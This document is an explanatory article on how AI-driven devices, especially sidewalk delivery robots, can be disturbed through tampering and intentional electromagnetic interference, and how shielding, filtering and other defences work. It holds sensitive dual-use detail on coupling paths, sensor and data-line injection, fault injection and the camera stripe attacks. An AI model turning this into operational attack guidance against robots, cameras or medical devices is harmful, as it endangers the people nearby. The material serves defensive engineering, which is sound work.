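# Protecting AI systems against tampering and electromagnetic interference

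## How an AI device can be disturbed or altered

Every AI system runs on physical parts. The model, the part that has learned its behaviour from examples, is stored as numbers in memory chips. A processor uses those numbers to calculate, and wires bring data in and carry commands out. Someone who opens the casing, changes what the memory holds or directs electromagnetic energy at the wiring can change what the system does without needing a password. Tampering is the deliberate alteration of a device. Electromagnetic interference is the unwanted effect of outside electric and magnetic fields on its circuits. Engineers call it intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI) when someone aims electromagnetic energy at a device to disturb, control or damage it.

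Digital devices store everything as bits, each a 0 or a 1. Eight bits can represent any whole number from 0 to 255. Changing the last bit moves the number by 1, and changing the first moves it by 128. A model's weights are the stored numbers that determine what it does, and training sets them. Inference means running the finished model on new input, which mostly involves multiplying by the weights and adding the results, many times over. Because the weights normally stay fixed during inference, a disturbed weight can spoil every answer until somebody reloads the model, whereas a disturbed input spoils only one.

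### From the camera to the wheels

A delivery robot that steers by camera has all the parts relevant to this section. Serve Robotics' *Annual Report on Form 10-K* for 2025 describes a fleet of more than 2,000 such robots on American sidewalks. They carry cameras, ultrasonic sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and their AI models identify sidewalk surfaces, obstacles, vehicles and pedestrians. Suppose a pedestrian steps in front of one of these robots.

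Light from the pedestrian falls on the image sensor, a grid of millions of photodiodes. Each photodiode builds up electric charge in proportion to the light it receives, as *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) explains, and the sensor then reads out the charges one after another. At this stage, an attacker can use a misleading sign or a projected pattern to change the light without tampering with the electronics.

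An analog-to-digital converter then turns each charge into a number. *SoK* (Jiang, Long and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 80 studies of intentional electromagnetic interference (IEMI), identifies three converter inputs that an attacker might disturb: the voltage being measured, the clock signal that sets when it is measured, and the reference voltage it is compared against. Adding to the measured voltage makes a dark pixel read as a bright one. Shifting the reference voltage changes the scale of every reading. Most published attacks on sensors targeted the measured voltage, and only a few recent ones targeted the reference voltage.

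The analog-to-digital converter is an attractive target because the signals before it are weak. Analog sensors often work with a few thousandths of a volt, whereas a digital chip running at 2 volts might treat anything above 1 volt as a 1. Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues (2013) concluded in *Ghost Talk* that interference far too weak to upset digital logic can still drown out a sensor's reading.

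The numbers travel from the converter to the processing unit over a data line. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) compares the conductors inside a camera to a radio antenna, because they pick up outside fields. Engineers call this coupling, and its strength depends on the signal's frequency and power, the distance and the casing. If the energy adds a false signal that the system accepts as real, the attack is called signal injection. On a digital line, the disturbance has to be strong enough to turn a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, but flipping a single bit can then change a pixel's brightness from 20 to 148. Jiang and colleagues point out that, because the line carries every pixel in turn, interfering with it could have much the same effect as altering the voltages at thousands of converters.

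Each photodiode sits behind a filter that passes only one colour, so software in the processing unit works out each pixel's two missing colours from its neighbours. A wrong raw value therefore also changes the colour of the pixels around it.

The image and the weights are stored in main memory, usually on chips separate from the processor. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways of attacking them. Somebody with access to the board can flip bits with electromagnetic pulses or a laser, or can tap the connection between memory and processor and change the data in transit. In a Rowhammer attack, software flips bits in one row of memory by rapidly accessing the neighbouring rows, without physical access to the machine. Newer designs that stack memory and processor in a single package remove the exposed connection, so some security analyses of graphics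 processors treat such memory as trusted.

The processor then runs inference on the image. In a fault injection attack, an attacker briefly disturbs the processor's supply voltage or clock, which can make a circuit pass on a result before it has finished calculating, or make the processor skip an instruction. The fault is hard to reconstruct afterwards because the weights may be intact and the next calculation correct. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reason that such faults could corrupt the intermediate results of a robot's model, or put its camera and lidar data out of step so that it plans using outdated data. They extrapolate from attacks on simpler chips and from general principles. This is plausible because the circuits work in the same way, but it doesn't show how often a random fault would lead to a dangerous movement rather than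 a program crash or no visible effect.

If everything has worked so far, the processor sends a command to stop. An actuator such as a motor only converts energy from one form to another and cannot check where its input came from. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* (2022) gives the example of a smart lock, where a false signal on the motor's wires could turn the motor and unlock the door. Similarly, the robot's camera could detect the pedestrian and its model could decide correctly, but a false signal could still turn the wheels. Feng and colleagues note that an unexpected movement changes what the sensors pick up next, so an error at the motor also affects the model's next calculation.

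Serve Robotics fits its robots with a mechanical brake that stops them if the power, the electronics or the computer fails. The brake protects against many of the cruder attacks. But a false signal can mislead a sensor without causing any of these failures, and the robot then depends on conflicting readings from its other sensors to detect the error.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input deliberately changed to make a model give a wrong output. The attack exploits a weakness in what the model learned, while the hardware works as intended. Researchers first found that small changes to an image, kept within a fixed limit, could make a neural network misclassify it. Later work extended the attack to physical objects. Feng and colleagues cite printed patches that cause misclassification when placed in a scene, and altered road signs that a recognition system misreads.

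Electromagnetic interference can have a similar result to a sticker on a road sign. Passers-by can see the sticker, but they can't see the effect of a signal that enters between the photodiodes and the processor, because it changes only the robot's image of the street. The model receives this false image as an altered input, so the two fields of research overlap at this point. They overlap less further along the chain, where a flipped bit in the weights changes the model itself and a false signal at the motor bypasses it.

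### How close the attacker has to be

An attacker with physical access to a device can open it, replace parts, connect instruments to the board or read its memory. Manufacturers often leave connectors on a circuit board for testing and repair. If these are not locked, an attacker can use a standard debugging tool to halt the processor and read or change what it stores. A delivery robot is easier to reach than a server in a guarded building because it spends most of its working day alone in public. In The Business Times' *This robot will deliver your food, if it doesn’t get smashed first* (2026), the analyst Dan Ives puts the American total at roughly 5,000 robots. Most work without incident, but people have kicked them, tipped them over and in one case tried to throw one off a bridge. The vandals did not target the electronics, but these cases show that strangers can get at a robot for long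 enough to do so.

Other attackers need only stand near the device or leave a small transmitter close to it. Most published IEMI attacks require this proximity or direct contact, because they were meant to prove that an effect exists, often with bulky laboratory equipment. In this literature, attacks from a distance are typically carried out from several metres away, with some reported beyond six. According to Jiang and colleagues, researchers have largely not verified their common assumption that a stronger amplifier and a better antenna would extend the range. They add that precise attacks depend heavily on distance, angle and position, so many work only against a stationary target. In that respect, a robot waiting outside a restaurant is easier to attack than one travelling at its top speed of 11 miles per hour.

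Finally, an attacker can physically disturb a device without being near it, by running software on the same hardware. Rowhammer is the best-known example. Lee and colleagues describe another, in which several customers of a cloud service share one reprogrammable chip and one customer's circuit observes or disturbs another's. This matters more for models on rented servers than for a robot that runs only its maker's code, unless someone gets malicious software onto the robot.

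An attacker who helps design or make a chip can add a hidden circuit, called a hardware trojan, before the device is sold. The trojan stays inactive until a rare condition triggers it, so routine factory tests are likely to miss it. Chip designers buy blocks of circuitry from other firms and send their designs to outside factories, and each of these steps gives someone else an opportunity to add a trojan.

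### Disrupting, controlling and stealing

How much an attacker needs to know depends on the aim. An attack meant to disrupt a device only has to make it malfunction, for example by filling a camera image with noise or halting a robot. It needs no precise timing, and a rough idea of how the target works can be enough. An attack meant to control a device has to produce a particular result, such as an image from which a pedestrian is missing or a command to turn left. The attacker then generally needs to know when the device takes its measurements, how large a false signal to add, and what the system will do with the result. Attackers may buy an identical device to learn this, but Jiang and colleagues still consider exact alignment with a device's internal timing difficult and relatively rare in published work. A demonstration that interference can blind a camera is therefore weak evidence that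 someone could make the same camera show a chosen scene.

Stealing information from a device leaves it working. The target may be the model's weights, which can take a great deal of data and computing to produce, or users' private data. A thief with access to the board can remove a memory chip soon after the power goes off and read it in another machine, because the contents fade gradually. A less direct method is to measure the chip's power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions, which vary with the data it handles, and infer part of that data. This is harder with chips built for AI than with ordinary processors, because AI chips perform many calculations at once in a fixed pattern and an observer often gets only totals. However, Lee and colleagues warn that even coarse leaks pose a significant risk.

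### Accident and intent

Circuits also fail without being attacked. Lightning, electric trains and transformers all produce interference strong enough to affect modern electronics, and heat, wear and unstable power cause other faults. Electromagnetic compatibility (EMC) is the engineering practice of making devices that neither emit too much interference nor fail under ordinary levels of it. Most electronic products must pass EMC tests, but researchers have repeatedly disturbed such products with signals designed for the purpose. EMC balances protection against cost, size and performance, and its designers never promised security against an adversary, so Jiang and colleagues do not blame careless engineering.

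Accidental and deliberate interference involve the same physics and may do the same damage. For example, a stray reflection and a hostile laser can each put a false obstacle into a lidar's data. The statistics of accidents and attacks differ, however. An engineer can estimate how often lightning will strike and accept a small risk that two safeguards fail together. An attacker can look for the one frequency at which a casing leaks, wait for the worst moment, try again after a failure and attack both safeguards at once.

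Research on deliberate interference began in the 1960s with studies of the electromagnetic pulse from high-altitude explosions as a means of disabling aircraft and communications. In 1962 the pulse from the American nuclear test Starfish Prime coupled into power lines and blacked out street lights in Hawaii, according to the physicists' society APS. By the late 1990s researchers were examining what powerful transmitters could do to civilian equipment. Precise attacks on chips followed. *Injection of transient faults using electromagnetic pulses* (Dehbaoui, Dutertre and colleagues, 2012) reports that in 2002 Jean-Jacques Quisquater and David Samyde applied a brief, intense magnetic field to a microprocessor and caused errors in its memory cells and on its internal data line. In 2013 Foo Kune and colleagues used low-power signals to imitate a heartbeat, making a heart monitor show a pulse of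 66 beats per minute for a simulated patient in ventricular fibrillation, a deadly rhythm. False signals sent from 1 to 2 metres away in open air also made implantable cardiac devices withhold pacing or deliver shocks, but the range fell to under 5 centimetres in salt water, which imitates the body better. More than 70 further attack papers had appeared by 2025, and work on defences has lagged well behind.

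### Three kinds of tamper protection

Tamper-resistant hardware, such as a chip set in tough resin, is hard to open or alter. Tamper-evident hardware, such as a case with a seal that breaks when opened, shows afterwards that somebody opened it. Tamper-responding hardware reacts to the attempt, for example by erasing its keys, the secret numbers needed to read encrypted data.

A device can combine locks, seals and alarms, and the right mixture depends on where it spends its time. Serve Robotics' delivery robots have a cargo compartment that opens only through the delivery app or with a code, encrypted data storage, location tracking and an alarm. If someone tampers with a robot despite the lock, the alarm only draws attention, whereas erasing the encryption keys would make the stored data useless to a thief. Seals would suit these robots fairly well because someone could check them at the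 depot, where the robots return every night for charging and maintenance. On a sensor that nobody visits for a year, a broken seal might be found long after the tampering. All of these measures address physical tampering. A transmitter a metre away can interfere with a device without breaking a seal or forcing a lock, so keeping its energy out depends on the design of the casing, cables and circuits.

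## How electromagnetic energy enters a circuit, and how it is kept out

A wire picks up outside fields because a passing electromagnetic wave pushes the electrons in the metal back and forth. The resulting voltage adds to whatever signal the wire already carries, and the circuit at the end of the wire receives only the sum. Jiang and colleagues, whose review covers work published between 2000 and August 2025, express this in one equation:

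V(t) = V_true(t) + T(V_adv(t))

- V(t) is the voltage that the circuit reads at time t.
- V_true(t) is the voltage it would read without an attack, for example the output of one pixel in a camera.
- V_adv(t) is the signal that the attacker, or adversary, sends out.
- T, the transfer function, describes how much of that signal arrives and in what form. If the attacker's signal swings by 10 volts and the wire picks up 0.1 volts, T has reduced it a hundredfold.

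How much electromagnetic energy enters a circuit depends on the distance and angle between attacker and target, the materials of the casing and the board, and the position of the wire. It also depends heavily on the signal's frequency. According to *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, the transfer of power from the wave to the circuit peaks at the wire's resonant frequency. The wire's length largely determines this frequency. A device that withstands a powerful transmitter at one frequency may therefore fail under a weaker one at another. Researchers mostly find these vulnerable frequencies by experiment, because real circuits are hard to model.

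### From a false voltage to a wrong number

Jiang and colleagues call any component that turns a voltage into a digital value a sampler. This includes analog-to-digital converters and the input pins of digital chips, which only distinguish 0 from 1. They write the three inputs an attacker might disturb as V(t) for the signal, C(t) for the clock and R(t) for the reference. An N-bit converter's reading is (2^N − 1) × V/R, rounded to a whole number, with V/R limited to between 0 and 1.

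Suppose an 8-bit analog-to-digital converter has a reference of 2 volts and a pixel delivers 0.4 volts. The reading is 255 × 0.4/2, or 51. An attacker who adds 0.4 volts to the signal doubles the reading to 102. Halving the reference to 1 volt gives the same reading without changing the pixel's signal. Interference with the clock can make the converter read too early. If the pixel's voltage has reached only 0.24 volts by then, the reading is 31. Power cables are particularly useful to an attacker because a disturbance on them can reach the signal, the reference and the clock.

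Once the signal voltage V reaches the reference voltage R, the converter returns 255, and further interference doesn't change the output. Strong interference can therefore turn a pixel white, but an attacker who wants a particular shade of grey has to keep V below R.

Digital inputs are harder to disturb than analog ones. According to a lecture published by SPQR Lab (2025), the false voltage needed is 0.1 to 0.2 volts for analog signals and around 5 volts for digital and motor-control signals. Many digital inputs also use two thresholds. The chip registers a 1 above the upper threshold and a 0 below the lower one, and in between it keeps the previous value, so small disturbances have no effect. However, Zhang and Rasmussen (2022), in *Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Differential Signaling*, found that a signal slightly too weak to cross a chip's threshold in one swing could still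 flip bits, because rapid swings gradually built up charge at the input.

An attacker can use a fast signal, which enters the circuit easily, to produce a slow change that looks like a real measurement. The frequencies that couple well into short wires are often far higher than the rate at which a sensor takes readings, so the false signal may rise and fall a thousand times between readings. It would average out to zero if the circuit had no imperfections. But an amplifier may respond more strongly to upward swings than to downward ones, which leaves a steady false voltage, an effect called rectification. In another effect, called aliasing, a converter that samples a very fast wave at regular intervals may record a slow one, just as a spoked wheel on film can seem to turn slowly backwards.

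### Four coupling paths

In capacitive coupling, the attacker's electrode and a conductor in the target act like the two plates of a capacitor, and a changing electric field between them moves charge in the target. These attacks are usually aimed at touchscreens because they sense small changes in capacitance. Jiang and colleagues report a greatest attack distance of 7 cm for this path.

In inductive coupling, a changing magnetic field induces a voltage in a loop of wire. Researchers have used it against microphones, motors and magnetic sensors, and the review gives a maximum range of 15 cm. That figure comes from drone research. *Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Cyber–Physical Systems* (Dayanıklı, 2021) describes a flight test in which signals from a transmitter controlled a small aircraft's wing flaps. The transmitter was mounted on the aircraft with carbon-fibre rods, 15 cm from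 the fuselage. Indoors, the same research achieved a range of up to 50 cm. The flight showed that interference can steer a drone, but it did not show that someone on the ground could do this.

In radiated coupling, an electromagnetic wave travels through space from an antenna to the circuit. Most published attacks use this path, and a few have worked from more than 6 metres away, including attacks on a lidar and a smart speaker.

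Capacitive and inductive coupling weaken faster with distance than radiated coupling does. Close to a source, some of the electric and magnetic fields stay bound to it and fade quickly. Yilmaz, in a research abstract from the University of Texas, describes fields near a circuit as falling with the inverse of the distance, its square or its cube. Analog Devices' *Passing EMI Compliance Testing the First Time* explains that radiated energy instead spreads over an ever larger surface, so it weakens less steeply. A capacitive or inductive attack that works at 10 cm may therefore fail at a metre, while a radiated attack is more likely to work at longer range.

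In conducted coupling, interference travels along a cable. Jiang and colleagues describe this path as having the shortest range because the attacker needs a physical connection, usually through the power supply. However, the attacker can make that connection away from the device. *PowerRadio* describes attacks that sent interference to sensors through the ground wire of a building's electrical system, so the attacker did not need to approach the sensors or have them in view. The researchers added stripes to a surveillance camera's picture and sent inaudible voice commands to conference microphones. An assessment that considered only the attacker's distance from the device would miss such attacks. Turner, writing in Interference Technology, calls access the most critical question in protection, and includes access to incoming power and communication cables as well as to the equipment.

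### Why disruption is easier than control

A continuous wave at roughly the right frequency can be enough for a disrupting attack. A controlling attack has to produce a chosen sequence of readings, and the right sequence depends on what the device is already doing. Jiang and colleagues give the example of smart glasses with a touch sensor that switches them on and off. A false touch reverses the glasses' current state, so an attacker who doesn't know whether they are on cannot choose the outcome.

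Some controlling attacks need only relative timing, meaning that the false readings must follow each other correctly but can start at any moment. Injecting a spoken command into a microphone is one example. Pressing a chosen key on a touchscreen needs absolute timing, because the screen scans its surface line by line and the false signal must coincide with the right line. An attacker can learn the timing by listening to the target's own electromagnetic emissions. In laboratory tests on a simple data cable, Dayanıklı synchronised the attack this way and forced in the desired bits with more than 98% success. But the emissions are weak, so the listener often has to be very close. An attacker can also trigger an event and count from it. Some keyboards sleep to save energy, and researchers used a false wake-up signal to start a scan at a known time.

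Controlling the amplitude is similarly difficult. A false signal on a digital line only has to be strong enough to cross a threshold, but making a thermometer read 80 degrees instead of 70 requires a signal of the right strength. In the converter example above, 0.4 volts of interference changed a reading from 51 to 102. If the target moves a little and T rises by a quarter, the same transmission adds 0.5 volts and the reading becomes 115.

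An attacker could correct such errors by watching the target's readings and adjusting the signal. In almost all the controlling attacks that Jiang and colleagues reviewed, the researchers could do this because they could see the sampler's output. A real attacker outside a closed casing could not see it, which is one of the strongest reasons to doubt that the same control is possible outside the laboratory. This obstacle may not last, because *Injected and Leaked* (2026) presents a method of injecting a signal into an analog circuit to make the circuit leak information about its internal voltages. The method is meant for eavesdropping, and an attacker using it to guide a controlling attack would also have to interpret the leak quickly enough to respond.

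Zhang and Rasmussen's experiment shows how quickly false messages become harder to insert as they get longer. They tried to insert one into a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, the shared pair of wires over which the electronic units in a car exchange data. The wires were idle, which an attacker cannot count on in traffic, and the antenna was about 5 cm away. In preliminary tests, each bit flipped with a probability of about 0.74, and the message needed 29 flips. If every flip were independent, the chance of all 29 succeeding would be 0.74^29, or about 2 in 10,000. However, the flips came in nine groups, and flipping the first bit of a group made the later bits more likely to flip. If the later bits always flipped, the chance would be 0.74^9, or about 7 in 100. The measured success rate, 3 in 1,000, lay between the two.

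Despite the low success rate, the receiver accepted at least one false message a second on average, because 1,000 attempts took only two seconds. It would act on each message as soon as it arrived. An attacker who can repeat an attack without consequences does not need a high success rate. Corrupting a genuine message would be easier than inserting a false one, since a single wrong bit is normally enough for the receiver's error check to reject the message.

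Dayanıklı's drone tests allow a more direct comparison between disrupting a system and controlling it. With the same transmitter power, an attack that locked a wing flap in its neutral position worked at 50 cm, while one that moved it to chosen angles worked at 25 cm. Disruption is even easier when devices are designed to wait while another seems to be transmitting. *Brokenwire* (2022) describes a wireless attack that stops an electric car's charging session by interrupting communication between the car and its charger. Because both devices follow this waiting rule, a very weak signal can keep them from communicating, and the attack could affect a whole fleet of vehicles at once.

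### Removing the antennas

Wires let the energy in, so a designer can start by using fewer and shorter ones. Keeping the conductive tracks on a circuit board short, or burying them between grounded layers, reduces T and gives an attacker less to aim at. Mohammed found in *Physical Layer Data Integrity Attacks and Defenses in Cyber-Physical Systems* that a board's structure made its tracks difficult to attack, but that an attack was still possible with enough power.

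Via fences, a well-known layout technique, were much weaker on real boards than in theory. A via is a metal-lined hole that connects the layers of a circuit board, and a via fence is a row of them around the edge, meant to stop energy from leaking in from the side. *A Study on the Radiated Susceptibility of Printed Circuit Boards* (2021) first simulated a board with no components. The densest fence reduced the induced voltage by 35 to 45 decibels (dB) over most of the frequency range. Each 10 dB reduction means ten times less power, so 40 dB means 10,000 times less.

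When the researchers added the tracks and connection points that any working board needs, most of the benefit disappeared. The fence still reduced interference by 5 to 20 dB at some frequencies, but slightly increased it at others. Tests on four manufactured boards agreed with the simulation. The energy was entering through the gaps that components and tracks leave in the upper metal layer, so even sealing the edges completely in the simulation made almost no difference. Designers have little reason to leave out a via fence, since it costs almost nothing and a board with an extra shielding layer might behave differently, but they should not count on it for 40 dB. Jiang and colleagues give layout changes their highest rating for robustness, but note that few researchers have checked them under realistic conditions. They also point out that there is no systematic method for finding every wire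 that might act as an antenna, so designers usually learn of one when somebody attacks it.

Where a long cable is unavoidable, differential signalling can cancel interference. The sender uses two wires whose voltages move in opposite directions, and the receiver measures only the difference between them. Because the wires run side by side, outside interference adds about the same voltage to both. If wires at 3 volts and 2 volts each gain 0.7 volts, they rise to 3.7 and 2.7 volts, and the difference is still 1 volt. Twisting the wires together keeps their exposure equal. USB, Ethernet and HDMI cables all use this method.

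Zhang and Rasmussen describe the output of a real receiver as follows:

o = G_dm · v_dm + G_cm · v_cm + F(v_dm, v_cm) + n

Here v_dm is the difference between the two wires, which carries the message, and v_cm is their average, which carries the interference. G_dm and G_cm are the factors by which the receiver amplifies each, F is distortion and n is random noise. Within the frequency range the receiver was built for, it weakens the average by at least 70 dB and distortion is negligible, so almost no interference reaches the output. At higher frequencies, small asymmetries between the two inputs matter more and both G_cm and F grow, so a false signal appears in the output even if it entered both wires equally. Zhang and Rasmussen tested five receiver chips and got signals through all of them this way. Differential signalling therefore protects well against ordinary noise but only weakly against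 an attacker who can choose the frequency. An attacker can also use an imbalance between the wires, so that they pick up different amounts of interference.

Optical fibre carries data as light, and outside fields do not induce a voltage in glass, so the cable does not pick up electromagnetic interference. When building the attack on the drone, Dayanıklı sent commands to the transmitter by fibre so that the interference would not corrupt them. Jiang and colleagues rate fibre as highly robust even under intense interference, but adopting it requires a substantial redesign. Fibre cannot protect the electronics at either end, where a sensor produces a voltage and a receiver turns the light back into one.

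### Shields

A shield is a conductive layer around a circuit that reflects or absorbs incoming energy. Simulations in *ReThink* (2024), a study of the inverters that connect solar panels to the power grid, suggest that 2 mm of various metals would meet military and aviation requirements under ideal conditions. *Assault and Battery* (2023), which examines attacks on power converters, notes that a light mesh weakens some signals but a thick copper housing works much better. However, thick copper is heavy and expensive, which matters in a battery-powered robot.

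A 40 dB shield lets through one ten-thousandth of the power. Because power varies with the square of voltage, the false voltage inside falls to a hundredth of what it would be without the shield. An attacker can restore it by sending 10,000 times as much power. Foo Kune and colleagues used less than 10 watts in their early attacks on medical devices and microphones. An attack that works with 10 watts unshielded would need 100,000 watts to have the same effect through a 40 dB shield.

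The attacker can instead keep the power fixed and move closer. In free space, the power that reaches a target falls with the square of the distance, so the attacker has to be 100 times closer to make up a factor of 10,000. An attack that worked from 6 metres now works only from 6 cm.

This rule applies to radiated waves. Very close to the source, the field may fall with the cube of the distance, and the power therefore with the sixth power of the distance. An attacker can then overcome 40 dB of shielding by moving only about 4.6 times closer. An inductive attack that worked from 15 cm would have to move in to roughly 3 cm, if the shield blocked that kind of field equally well. Shielding therefore reduces the range of distant attackers much more than that of attackers who are already almost touching the device.

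Jiang and colleagues rate shielding as low in robustness because an attacker can overcome it with a stronger transmitter. *Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Actuator Systems* raises the same objection. No shield is absolute, but the rating understates the value of shielding, because it makes attacks harder to hide. A person could not leave a 100,000-watt transmitter unnoticed beside a restaurant door, and an attacker who has to come within 6 cm risks being seen.

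The more serious weakness is that a real casing seldom provides 40 dB everywhere. Each cable needs a hole to enter, and according to *Assault and Battery*, the attack signal can couple onto the cable outside the casing and travel in along it. Ventilation slots and seams also leak, more at some frequencies than at others, and the attacker will look for the worst of them. Many sensors must also be exposed to the thing they measure. *Trick or Heat?* (2019), a study of attacks on temperature sensors, points out that a shield around an exposed sensor works only if it has a good electrical connection to ground. That connection gives the induced current a harmless path.

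### Filters

A low-pass filter lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. It suits a sensor whose true signal changes slowly, because most of the attacker's energy lies outside the frequency range the circuit needs. Many boards already contain small capacitors that do this, which designers add to reduce ordinary noise.

The filter has to come before the amplifier. If the false signal reaches the amplifier first, rectification may turn it into a steady voltage, which a downstream low-pass filter passes just as it would a real measurement. A filter also cannot remove interference that enters after it. Jiang and colleagues warn that a short stretch of wire between the filter and the chip can make even a very expensive filter ineffective. In the attacks described in *PowerRadio*, electrical asymmetry in the circuit allowed interference from the ground wire to bypass filtering altogether.

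Stronger filtering can disrupt a circuit's normal operation. A designer cannot simply filter out the high frequencies on a fast data line, because the data signal needs them. In a power converter, which constantly measures and corrects its own output, a badly designed filter can delay the feedback and make the output oscillate. One proposed filter would adapt to the electromagnetic noise measured in its surroundings, removing more interference without limits fixed in advance.

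### Detecting interference and hiding the timing

Some defences detect electromagnetic energy that gets in, rather than blocking it. A device can carry an extra antenna to pick up unusual signals around it, or a spare wire that carries no data. Any voltage on the spare wire must come from outside, so when the device detects one, it can disregard its readings and, if it is a robot, come to a safe halt. Monitoring can reveal interference that shields and filters have missed, but it doesn't remove the false signal. It also has to distinguish an attack from a passing tram or a faulty power supply. A sensitive alarm will often stop a robot for no good reason, but making it less sensitive gives a careful attacker more room to stay within the normal range.

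Randomised sampling varies the moments at which a device takes readings, so an attacker can no longer line up a false signal with a particular one. A touchscreen or keyboard can also scan its lines in an unpredictable order. This turns many controlling attacks into disrupting ones, which helps when a false command is more dangerous than no command. However, a continuous signal can still drown out every reading. The timing or order must also be hard to predict. Jiang and colleagues lowered their assessment of this defence to moderate because recent research suggests that attackers can sometimes synchronise with sequences that only appear random.

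Related methods make a device harder to read or follow. Shielding its emissions keeps an eavesdropper from learning its timing. Mohammed tested a circuit that keeps switching a signal between different paths on the board, so an attacker doesn't know which one to target. Zhang and Rasmussen proposed switching a sensor on and off in a secret pattern. A false signal that doesn't follow the pattern can be detected because it is present when the sensor is off.

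### Two myths, and defences that nobody has tested

Jiang and colleagues argue that all EMC engineering involves compromises that inevitably leave some part of a circuit less protected. They therefore reject the idea that attacks succeed because the devices have substandard EMC, which they call the first of two myths in this research. *ReThink* supports their argument with attacks that disturbed the voltage and current sensors of solar inverters that already contained EMC countermeasures.

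No one has built and measured most of the remedies that papers on attacks propose. These papers commonly end with a short list of remedies such as shielding, filtering and twisted cables, which makes the problem look easy to solve and gives rise to the second myth, that the available defences are adequate. The review's comparison of defences cites the same single defence study, with Mohammed as lead author, for shielding, optical fibre and the cancelling of common interference, and it cites none for low-pass filters or randomised sampling. *Taxonomy and Challenges of Out-of-Band Signal Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2019) had already found that most of the discussion of countermeasures was theoretical. Jiang and colleagues blame the difficulty of manufacturing test hardware, and an academic culture that values a new attack above the careful evaluation of a defence.

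The benefit of a via fence shrank from about 40 dB to almost nothing when researchers tried it on a realistic board, and other defences may lose their benefit in the same way. Mohammed's research is a better model for evaluating defences because it ranked several countermeasures by measured effectiveness and considered how an attacker would adapt to each.

The attacks are limited too, since most have worked only at short range. This is partly because of laboratory limits. Zhang and Rasmussen attribute their 5 cm range partly to radio regulations and the strength of their amplifier, and expect an attacker with more money who ignored the regulations to do better. But distance, like shielding, raises the power an attacker needs. Going from 5 cm to 5 metres would take at least 10,000 times the power, and more if the field near the antenna falls off steeply. Dayanıklı calculated that the power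 needed against the drone rises sharply beyond 2 metres. Reported ranges are also hard to compare because each group uses its own equipment and its own definition of success, so Jiang and colleagues want a common benchmark.

The lack of tested defences therefore matters most for devices that strangers can approach. For a computer in a locked room, a few metres of distance and control over the power and data cables defeat most of the published attacks. A delivery robot waiting on a pavement has neither protection. If it works as intended, a 40 dB shield may force an attacker who could otherwise operate from across the street to hold a transmitter against the casing. The robot's maker therefore has good reason to measure the shield on the finished robot, with the cables attached and the sensors exposed.

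## False signals in cameras and lidar

Cameras are hard to shield because light has to reach them. Köhler, Baker and Martinovic point out in *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors* (2021) that a fine metal mesh in front of the sensor would spoil the picture and give only limited protection. Lidar has a similar problem because its laser light has to leave the casing and come back.

### From light to a picture

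Cameras use two main types of image sensor. In a CCD (charge-coupled device) sensor, the charges from all the photodiodes move row by row along a chain of registers to a single measuring circuit, which amplifies each charge and converts it into a number. A CMOS (complementary metal-oxide-semiconductor) sensor has a measuring circuit in every pixel. CMOS sensors are cheaper and have almost entirely replaced CCDs in phones, cars and other consumer products. Microscopes, telescopes, barcode scanners and some surveillance cameras still use CCDs because CCDs produce less noise and work better in weak light.

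The colour filters over the photodiodes usually form a repeating pattern of half green, a quarter red and a quarter blue. One row alternates between green and red, and the next between blue and green. An opaque cover blocks light from some photodiodes at the edge of the sensor. Heat still creates a little charge in these optically black pixels, so they show what an ordinary pixel would read in complete darkness. The camera subtracts this baseline from the picture, fills in each pixel's missing colours and corrects the colour balance.

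Interference can enter a camera at several points. In a CCD, weak charges travel a long path before they are measured, and the amplifier at the end boosts any false signal along with the real one. A CMOS sensor measures the charge almost where it arises, which leaves less opportunity for interference, but the digital values still have to cross a cable or circuit board to the processing unit. Image processing normally removes noise, but it has failed to remove this kind of interference, according to *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*.

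### Noise, stripes and false pictures

Köhler and colleagues put a camera and a small antenna inside a shielded box and compared pictures taken with the transmitter on and off. The transmitter's maximum power was a tenth of a watt. From 3 cm away, it distorted the pictures from both CCD cameras they tested, an industrial camera and a cheap surveillance camera. They tried distances of up to 50 cm with the industrial camera and concluded that a transmitter this weak would not work from farther away. Two CMOS cameras, a webcam and a dome surveillance camera, showed no effect at 3 cm.

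The researchers then placed barcodes in front of the industrial camera. With suitable exposure, the reading software normally found the barcodes in more than 99% of frames. Random interference reduced this to 1% at one camera setting, although a person would barely have noticed the noise in the picture. Longer exposures made the attack less effective, probably because the black bars stood out more from the white background.

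The researchers could also draw a logo in a dark picture that Google's image-recognition service read correctly. They could not control its position or colour. They had assumed that a real attacker cannot see the camera's output and so cannot align the false signal with the frame.

Attackers can also interfere with CMOS cameras through the data line. For years, people had reported purple stripes, with no obvious cause, across pictures from their phones, webcams and small computers. In *GlitchHiker*, Jiang, Ji and colleagues (2023) produced the stripes deliberately and worked out how they arise. The line they studied uses differential signalling, but the interference affected its two wires unequally, so subtracting one signal from the other did not remove it. The receiving chip checks each row of the picture for errors and discards any row that fails, and the next row moves up into its place.

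A lost row misaligns the colour pattern. Suppose a lawn gives raw values of 120 for green, 60 for red and 40 for blue. If a blue-green row lands where the software expects a green-red one, the software reads the blue value of 40 as green and the green value of 120 as red. In the row below, it reads the green value of 120 as blue and the red value of 60 as green. The lawn now has values of about 120 for red, 120 for blue and 50 for green, so it looks purple. The colours stay wrong until another lost row realigns the pattern, so the error appears as a band. Grey objects keep their colour because their three values are equal.

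The error check caught the damaged row in these tests, but closing the gap left by that row gave the wrong colours to every row below. If many rows go missing, the bottom of the picture also fills with leftover rows from the previous frame.

All eight camera systems that Jiang, Ji and colleagues tested were vulnerable. They included three developer kits, two dashboard cameras, a home surveillance camera, an access-control terminal and a phone. The greatest attack distance was 30 cm, but most of the limits listed for individual devices were between 1.5 and 8.2 cm.

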